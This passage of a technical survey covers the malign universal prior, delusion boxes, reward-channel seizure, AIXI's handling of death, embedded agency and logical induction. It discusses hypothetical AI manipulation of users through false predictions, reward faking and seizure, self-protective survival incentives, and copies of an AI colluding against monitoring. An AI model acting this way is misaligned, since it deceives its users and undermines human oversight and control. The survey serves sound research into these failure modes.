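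Different groups of simulators might want different things, and their influences might cancel out. Xu answers that the weight of a universe falls exponentially with the length of its program, so a single simple universe may dominate. If 100 universes had equal weight, each could try to influence a given decision with 1% probability, which would give each a hundredth of the available resources on average. This would require groups that can't communicate to settle on the same arrangement. They would also have to consider this a better use of computing power than pursuing something they value in their own universe.

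Another objection is that the simulators can't predict how anyone will use the prior they can influence. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can calculate it or simulate a person who uses it exactly. The simulators could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly, so it would give little weight to a program that has to compute an entire universe before making its first prediction. On this view, the simulators can't influence the approximations whose use they can predict.

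The usual reply is that one can manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert advising a government can guess what will make officials trust one adviser over another without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the simulators need to know only what data the user will have and which prediction would be useful, and they might work this out by general reasoning. The objection therefore doesn't prove that manipulation is impossible, but it does reveal a gap in the original argument, which doesn't specify an approximation even though whether simulators can influence one depends on which it is.

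Wyeth thinks the argument is not obviously flawed but requires a lot from the simulators' universe. That universe must be simple, produce intelligent life without special instructions, and do so early enough that a short program can point to the right time. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, a desire Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. The user must also be able to reason about them, at least roughly. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

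### When one wrong prediction is enough

The universal prior's total prediction loss is bounded, which seems to rule out lasting manipulation. In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth pointed out that malign hypotheses therefore lose weight if they keep making false predictions, so training the predictor on enough data before using it should make them harmless.

With the invented numbers above, the honest hypothesis takes 600 bits, so the predictor's total extra loss is at most 600 bits. Each time it gives the truth a probability of only 1/1,024, it loses 10 bits, so it can make at most 60 such mistakes. That would be excellent for a weather forecaster, but the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and the simulators choose the moment. They could predict perfectly for years and then use their first false prediction to persuade the user to give up control of something important.

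Christiano answered Wentworth that malign hypotheses can predict accurately except on important decisions where the user gets no feedback. They then lose no weight, because the user never learns that the prediction was wrong. In Kosoy's example, the false prediction is that something wonderful will happen if an AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI may discover that the prediction was false, but only after it has replaced itself. If an AI chooses its own actions, the simulators can also control it as the dogmatic prior does, with a threat that the AI never tests.

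Wentworth replied that the problem then depends heavily on how people use the predictor. If they can identify the kinds of decision that matter and find out the right answers, they can train it on those decisions, and the guarantee applies. Wentworth also noted that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, which excludes any world that contains an exact universal predictor. Wentworth expects a good theory of agents that are part of their world would also solve the malign prior problem. Christiano was doubtful, because a predictor with a reflective oracle can be one of its own hypotheses and still seems to have the same problem.

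Even without feedback, a predictor gains some protection as time passes. A program must specify when the simulators will intervene, and at most 1,023 moments can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits. Wyeth therefore expects the predictor to learn eventually that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, as the easily described moments pass without intervention. But it learns this slowly, because over a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, and a moment that matters to the simulators may be one of them. Wyeth concedes that the possibility of intervention could influence decisions for many years.

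### A simulation argument without the universal prior

Demski's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026) describes such arguments as variations on Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, instead treats Christiano's argument as one case of a simpler one, and claims that the universal prior isn't essential.

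In Matolcsi's story, humanity has built an oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the results of decisions. During a dispute with aliens, people ask it whether their president would approve of the outcome ten years later if they went to war, and if they surrendered. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation created to influence real oracles. It also estimates that most civilizations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. The simulators would therefore show the president approving of surrender and regretting war, so the oracle predicts that surrender will turn out better.

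A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it believes it is in a simulation that contains little besides itself. The oracle and the farmer live in the same world but have different evidence about whether it is real.

Matolcsi's simulators give their simulations weight by running many of them, while Christiano's may need only one, in a place that a short program can describe. This difference is important because, under the universal prior, running more simulations adds little weight by itself. Specifying one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, which cuts the weight of each by a factor of a trillion, so together they weigh about as much as one simulation that needs no such label.

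Matolcsi's version is easier to follow, and it shows that giving up the universal prior might not be enough to avoid the problem. But it relies on a guess about how many simulations there are, which is just as hard to check as the guess about program lengths it replaces. Kosoy also thinks the problem is general, but for a different reason. In Kosoy's view, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as predictions of its own observations, and can reason well enough about what other universes might contain.

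Matolcsi concludes that we should ask the oracle about expected value instead of probability. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a small simulation where the decision affects one planet, and 0.1% to being in the real world, where it affects a million. The simulation contributes 0.999 planets to the expected stakes and the real world contributes 1,000, so the oracle should advise us as if the world were real. This works as long as the stakes inside the simulation are small. Simulators who could credibly promise enormous rewards would raise those stakes, and an agent with unbounded utility would then have the same problem as the victim of Pascal's mugging.

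### Limits on length and running time

If the universal prior includes simulated civilizations only because it ignores running time, penalizing running time might remove them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of each program's running time to its length. The penalty is mild. A program that takes a trillion times as long as another is penalized about 40 bits more, and one that takes 10^100 times as long is penalized about 332 bits more. This could still be enough to eliminate the simulators, because they have to evolve, understand their physics and study other universes before they can send a message.

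In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant went further and proposed a strict limit, giving equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. This predictor is computable and has a guarantee like the original one, that it does almost as well as any program within the limits. Other participants pointed out that simulating our universe takes so much computation that a practical time limit would exclude the honest hypothesis too. The best remaining programs would be efficient methods of prediction that don't simulate physics. Some might have goals of their own, and they could save a few false predictions for moments that matter without violating the guarantee.

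Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, gives a related reason for doubting the speed prior. A program could take a civilization's wishes into account without simulating it, by reasoning in general terms about how likely simulators are to exist and what they would want. Such reasoning might be both short and fast. A reader replied that the program would still have to determine what message the simulators would choose, and asked why this program should outweigh one that predicts the world without considering them. Taylor describes a way the fault could survive a time limit but doesn't show that it would.

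Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can contain parts that are not designed for speed. For example, a program might classify images by searching for a suitable neural network and then running it. If the whole program has to be fast, it may not have time to search for the fastest network, and the network it finds could waste computation on goals of its own.

Christiano doubts that the fault will matter much in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, since it could have used it to become smarter. Kosoy disagrees, because a predictor can reason about simulators without running them, as Taylor's program does. If Kosoy is right, the danger grows with the predictor's ability to reason about other universes.

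### Proposed remedies

One way to hinder the simulators is to stop them from learning which version of the prior a user will choose. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine using very precise historical data, which would take a lot of computation to reconstruct from another universe. The simulators could then no longer concentrate on the users whose machines favour them. This assumes that precise history is hard to simulate in every universe that matters, and that simulators in different universes can't cooperate to cover all the possible machines.

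A more direct approach is to correct the mistake Wyeth identified, by using a prior that takes into account that something inside the world is computing its predictions. Taylor calls this naturalized induction and warns that it leads to a new contest, in which aliens could build many predictors of the same kind, give them the data the human user is likely to have, and follow the data with a message of their choice. Most predictors with those data would then be under alien control, so the human's predictor would forecast the aliens' message. The aliens wouldn't need simulations, since they could fill spare galaxies with "zoos", real planets that resemble the Earth.

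The predictor could instead give more weight to situations in which its answer affects more of the universe, much as Matolcsi proposes for the oracle. A zoo planet would then count for little. But the designers would have to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any mistake, for example by giving a zoo control of a large but worthless region. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting this right. An AI could try to learn what matters by observing a human, but it would rely on predictions about that human, which the simulators could also manipulate.

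Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to remove the need for bridge rules. Like infra-Bayesianism, it uses sets of probability distributions, but each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside instead of from the agent's point of view. The agent knows its own program and looks for places in the universe where that program is running. To decide whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, and then that it would respond by raising its right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, it is running the program with a red room as input.

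The honest hypothesis then no longer needs a pointer to the user's camera. In the invented example, both pointers disappear and each hypothesis takes 400 bits. The number of copies of the agent that a universe runs with the same history also makes no difference in the theory, so aliens would gain nothing by running a million identical simulations instead of one. Malign hypotheses still exist, but Kosoy argues that they lose their astronomical advantage.

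Some safeguards make an AI stop and ask when its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano notes that such a safeguard fails if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. With a threshold of 95%, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would likewise never consider an honest hypothesis whose weight was 0.1%. Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses but doubts that this brings the honest hypothesis close enough, because simulators can still concentrate on important decisions.

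Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree about that universe, whatever their points of view. If this is true, the AI could become convinced that it was in a simulation only if its user would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Kosoy had not proved the conjecture when Filan's interview appeared in 2022.

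## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of its world

Kosoy's physicalist agent looks for places in the universe where its own program is running. AIXI can't do this, because its hypotheses describe only its environment, and nothing that happens inside them can change the rule AIXI uses to pick its actions. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such "dualistic" agents, like their video game player Alexei, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no fixed channels for input and output. It is smaller than its world, it can reason about and modify itself, and it is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it.

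Any real AI will be in Emmy's position, but if it reasons like AIXI, it will plan as though it were in Alexei's. Its actions can affect the wire that delivers its reward and the computer that runs it, and it may meet other agents much like itself.

### Faking the reward

AIXI can learn about the wire despite its dualism. A program can easily describe a world in which certain actions change the reward signal, and AIXI will choose those actions if they yield the most reward. In an early version of this argument, summarized in the encyclopedia-style article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on rewards to train it.

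Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model the problem with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other part is a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

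Suppose the agent assigns probability p to having such a box, and expects an average reward of r if it has one but doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least p, while leaving it alone is worth at most p · r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at a lower p. This threshold is two-thirds when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9.

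Ring and Orseau apply similar reasoning to three other agents. One has a goal defined by its observations, and it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Another tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. Both stop seeing the real world, whereas the reward maximizer only has to replace one number, its reward, and can still see everything else. The third agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing from data it has made up.

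An agent that gives itself a fake reward may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau consider a world that can also rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. With the box set to 1, the agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Most of these results are arguments, not theorems, and this one covers a special case, but the reasoning does not seem to depend much on the details.

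*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's remedy, which is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. An agent that cares about the health of the people in its model gains nothing by showing itself pictures of healthy people. The remedy requires an accurate model, but the defence is that an agent without one will have simpler problems first, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one. The designer has the harder task of specifying what matters in a model that the agent has not yet learned. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI to other utility functions is still vulnerable to the delusion box, because those functions score only the agent's inputs and outputs, and the box can fake the inputs.

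### Seizing the reward channel

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find its own way to control the reward signal, even if its designer gave it no delusion box. Their argument starts from an ambiguity in the data. If we send a large reward because something in the world pleased us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased us, and no observation can refute this.

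*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box and that the reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis.

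From then on, the agent tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, so it would compete with us for all the energy we need to live.

Michael Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
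2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the intended goal and against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal.
4. An experiment to tell the two apart is possible, and costs little under either hypothesis.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
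6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen gives deliberately optimistic estimates of the chance that each assumption fails. The highest is a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents. One reason is that designers may keep an agent close to human behaviour, which limits how freely it can experiment. But a single dangerous agent could cause a catastrophe. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every very advanced agent built by developers who aren't trying to avoid these assumptions will violate at least one of them.

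For AIXI itself, the third assumption looks the weakest. Its bias between the two hypotheses depends on the lengths of two programs. Suppose the camera hypothesis has a program 20 bits longer, which makes its probability about one in a million. The agent earns 0.6 per step and could earn 1 if that hypothesis is true, but testing it means giving up one step's reward. With rewards scaled as before, the expected gain from testing is about 0.0000004, and the expected loss is 0.6 · (1 − γ). The test is worthwhile if the agent looks ahead more than about 1.5 million steps, which is less than two days at ten steps a second. If the difference were 100 bits, it would have to look ahead more than 10^30 steps.

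Cohen concedes that a large bias is likely for an agent that has only ever played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is much simpler than a description of the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records who won. But Cohen argues that most economically useful agents will have to model the real world anyway, and the extra description then adds little to the program's length. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the program lengths it depends on, and the same is true of the claims about simulators in the malign prior argument.

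The essay also answers critics who doubt that trained agents try to maximize reward, since humans don't spend their lives maximizing dopamine. Cohen replies that humans have many innate drives that reinforcement did not teach them, and that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another must work out what produces reward to do well. This reply is stronger for the agent's behavior in the games than for everything else it does. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so the critics' doubt does not apply to it.

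A designer could instead try to make the fifth assumption false. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose an agent that cares only about the reward in its current episode, during which it and its human operator are sealed off from the outside world. Anything that threatens to open the seal ends the episode, so power over the outside world can't affect the rewards the agent cares about. They prove that, under a further assumption about its hypotheses, the agent eventually learns this and so has no incentive to seek such power. This design depends on physical confinement, which Cohen expects few developers to accept unless the law requires it.

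### Death as missing probability

An agent that protects its reward channel also has a reason to stay alive. Whether AIXI tries to stay alive depends on the probability its mixture loses when programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this lost probability as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no observation arrives, the agent can't act again, because its policy chooses actions only in response to observations.

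The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations and rewards can sum to less than one. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that a reward maximizer treats the missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to a maximizer's choices. Here it does, because the zero for death stays where it is. Suppose life pays 0.3 per step and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward:

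| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Death as missing probability | 0 | 0 |
| Death as an explicit state with its own reward | 0 | −1 |

The agent prefers life with the original rewards but death after the shift, unless the designer has included death as an explicit state whose reward shifts with the others. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks certain death if all rewards are negative.

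Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, this one has no explicit condition that a clever agent could get around. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that designers would have to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

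The safeguard also assumes that the missing probability corresponds to real destruction. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does, and a program getting stuck in an endless loop does not obviously mean that the agent dies. On their alternative reading, the missing output reflects only ignorance about what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The program then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the continuations, and a cautious agent judges each policy by its worst case in that set.

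If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, and the agent behaves exactly as if silence were death. The two readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If silence is treated as death, always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, compared with 1 for playing safe. But no reward in the example is below 1, so in the worst case a silence is followed by a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which is better than playing safe.

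This reading removes the suicidal reversal, because the worst possible reward shifts along with the others. It also makes the value easier to approximate, because a program can produce estimates that rise towards the true value, which is not generally possible under the death reading. But if the silence really was the agent's destruction, it is a mistake to assume that the agent would still earn 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, but AIXI could then represent its death only through hypotheses in which it survives and receives nothing.

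### What AIXI learns from surviving

On either reading, AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation is destroyed. For example, a program that simulates the physics of a robot controlled by AIXI has to insert AIXI's actions somewhere, such as at the motors, and it does so whatever has happened to the robot's processor. If a falling weight crushes the processor but spares the motors and the camera, the simulated robot carries on as before. AIXI also plans as though it will pick the best action at every later step, because its formula takes a maximum at each one.

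AIXI does have substitutes for this missing hypothesis, such as worlds where observations go blank or reward drops to zero after a certain action. It can also learn from a near miss if it loses reward as a result. For example, a blow to the casing that cuts off the camera for an hour and lowers AIXI's reward is ordinary evidence that such blows are bad. Its designers could also punish it for taking risks with its hardware.

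A harmless near miss has the opposite effect. Suppose AIXI starts out considering it equally likely that an action is safe and that it carries a 10% risk of death each time. Both hypotheses predict the same observations if AIXI survives. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of safety by 1/0.9, so AIXI is 89% sure that the action is safe after 20 survivals and 99.5% sure after 50. Martin and colleagues prove that survival can never shift these odds towards the risky hypothesis. Only AIXI's death could do that, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

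The agent is using Bayes' rule correctly. A safe world produces more survivors, and someone who began with the same beliefs and watched the agent survive would reach the same conclusion. But in a risky world every surviving agent is overconfident, and becomes more so with each risk it survives.

In another example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its observations don't change how likely it considers a deadly cliff relative to a harmless one. It becomes sure that it will survive if it keeps choosing the safe action, but not that it would survive the jump. How well AIXI avoids damaging itself therefore depends mostly on its prior, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests the threats that prior contains.

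### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

A natural repair is to let the agent's hypotheses cover its own behaviour as well as its surroundings. But it is then unclear how an agent that can predict its own choice should evaluate the alternatives. If the agent is certain that it won't take some action, calculating the expected utility given that action involves dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse case, in which an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic a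 conditional with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Wyeth and Hutter analyze the most direct way to make AIXI predict itself, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI uses a mixture of environments that take its actions as input. Joint AIXI instead applies the universal prior to the entire history, including actions, as if one program had produced all of it. To evaluate an action, it conditions this prior on the history so far and that action, then plans ahead as AIXI does. The prior gives every action nonzero probability, so the conditioning never requires dividing by zero.

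With this change, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, including an action the agent is only considering. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the world is generous and the agent presses the left button 90% of the time. In the other, the world is stingy and the agent presses the left button 10% of the time. If the agent supposes that it presses the left button, the generous world becomes 90% likely, so it presses that button even though the buttons do nothing. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.

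Joint AIXI can represent a world in which a blow to its processor makes all its later actions useless. But when it plans, it supposes that it takes a good action after the blow, and it treats that supposed action as evidence that the blow did no damage. It may therefore underestimate the danger unless the damage shows up immediately in its observations.

Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI fails to learn. Wyeth and Hutter prove a limited version of this for a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward is a copy of the action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. By contrast, ordinary AIXI's mixture always assigns this run at least the prior weight of the copying environment. The proof directly applies the theorem that the universal prior can fail to learn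 a copying rule when the other digits are arbitrary.

An adversary chooses the actions in this proof. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because the agent's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there are few guarantees about how well it can predict itself. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the harmful sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 forever, and the resulting history is simple enough for the predictor to learn. Whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments is still open.

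Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to 1 solves part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct next observation and reward approaches 1 in any computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, and they don't show how quickly the predictor learns. They also mention a variant that keeps all the joint hypotheses but weights each one only by how well it predicted observations and rewards. Its mixture always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's does, so it can't fail on the copying environment in the same way.

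### Worlds that contain similar agents

Predicting itself is more useful to an agent when its world contains other agents of the same kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole "universe", meaning the agent's own policy together with its environment and any other agents there. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself as evidence about the others.

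Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other copy does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it assigns probability p to the two choices matching, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

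The universal prior favours such matches. If an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated such agents needs about 2,000 bits for their policies, but one with two copies needs little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so a false link like the one between the left button and the generous world could persist.

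One proposal is a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, so that the true universe is among its hypotheses. This alternative to reflective oracles lets such agents predict one another without an infinite regress. They still have an incentive to fake or seize rewards, since they maximize a reward that arrives as an input. Cooperation between copies could make this problem worse if one copy is supposed to monitor another.

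### Whether AIXI is still a good model

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but they list among its shortcomings that it cannot see itself as embedded. Wyeth and Hutter defend the general approach on narrower grounds. They found it difficult to establish anything about joint AIXI, even the failures that others had assumed, and they think this vindicates Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs from outside.

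They also consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated answer to the embedding problem, because such an agent can learn about itself the same way it learns about anything else. They point to a better result on approximating it than any proved for AIXI. They are less impressed by a proposal from Orseau and Ring that treats the agent as only some bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. This proposal captures every aspect of embedding but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

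This defence is convincing about self-prediction, but it does not address the reward channel. Wyeth and Hutter also consider it a serious limitation that the reflective version still has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how such an agent would approach self-improvement, since it already draws every conclusion its hypotheses allow and has no slow or faulty reasoning to fix.

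## Logical induction: how it works and where it fails

A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can learn about itself, but like every ideal Bayesian, it still knows everything that follows from its hypotheses. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. This follows from basic arithmetic, and in probability theory a conclusion must be at least as probable as the statements that imply it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. A person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

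*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still not know what it will print, and more thought can settle the question without any new observation. The Dutch book argument for probability theory doesn't allow for such a person, because a bookmaker who knows one digit of π that they don't can sell them a bet that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker standard, under which a reasoner may lose some bets of this kind, but no bookmaker with an efficient strategy should be able to keep winning from it without limit.

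### Sentences as shares

The reasoner runs a market in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell shares in that sentence. The reasoner publishes new prices every day.

Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" adds proved sentences to a growing list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner must set good prices for sentences before their proofs appear.

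Each trader is a program whose computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day it outputs a strategy that specifies how many shares it will buy or sell at any given prices. The trader's holdings have a value in each possible world, which is a way of labeling sentences true or false that agrees with the list so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

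Suppose a sentence and its negation both have a price of $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. It profits without knowing which sentence is true, even if the axioms settle neither. If the prices stayed the same, it could repeat the trade every day, and after 1,000 days it would have made $200 without risking anything. This can't continue forever with a logical inductor, so the two prices must eventually add up to nearly $1.

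### Finding prices that traders can't beat

The algorithm has to account for how traders will react to the prices it sets, which can create a paradox. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price changes an order only slightly. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

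The trader in the earlier example might sell both shares when their prices add up to more than 1 and buy both when they add up to less, trading an amount of each equal to the difference between the sum and 1. With both prices at 0.60, it sells 0.2 of each share. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowers it by the number it sells, but keeps it between 0 and 1. The rule lowers both prices from 0.60 to 0.40. At 0.40, the trader buys 0.2 of each share, so the rule returns both prices to 0.60. However, the rule leaves any pair of prices that adds up to 1 unchanged, such as 0.50 and 0.50.

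Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At such prices, a trader either makes no trade, buys shares priced at $1, or sells shares priced at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to a fixed point by trying one list of prices after another, which makes it far too slow to be practical.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the algorithm combines them into a single fund. It numbers the traders and admits trader k on day k. It makes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. If a copy's orders might lose more than its budget and winnings can cover, the algorithm scales them down. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the fund, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

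The algorithm then sets each day's prices so that the fund gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total. The other copies' losses can offset at most $2 of any one copy's winnings, so if one copy could win without limit, the fund would too. Therefore, no trader can exploit the market.

This argument also limits how much each trader can win. The tenth trader's copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/2,048, so it can win at most about $6,000. For the thirtieth trader, the limit is over $6 billion. A trader's place in the list therefore acts like a prior weight, and the market may be slow to learn a pattern that only a trader far down the list can recognize.

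### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many guarantees from the single requirement that no efficient trader exploits the market. The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between, for example, 0.40 and 0.60. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

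A logical inductor can also learn a pattern long before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the last. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write for any n. As n grows, the price on day n of the nth of these sentences approaches $1, even if the run that would prove it takes millions of years. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can list efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

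When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor learns the right frequencies. If no efficient method predicts very distant digits of π, it gives each of them a probability of about 10% of being a 7. It is also well calibrated, but the guarantee is weaker for some sequences. For example, sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and more, where every sentence in a group is true if a certain unpredictable digit is even. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, but after a large group turns out true, the vast majority of all the sentences so far will be true. For such sequences, the average probability is only guaranteed to keep returning to the proportion of true sentences.

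The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided is always strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) connects this result to the universal prior. If the language contains an infinite sequence of symbols that the axioms do not constrain, we can treat them as unknown binary digits. The limiting prices give every finite string of these digits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it.

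A logical inductor also forms reasonable beliefs about itself. For sentences of the form "my price for this sentence on day n will be below 0.80", its prices approach 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. Its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to set later, so it learns not to rate a sentence unlikely today if it expects to rate it likely tomorrow. It learns to expect that no particular computation will find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

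### No computable limit on the wait

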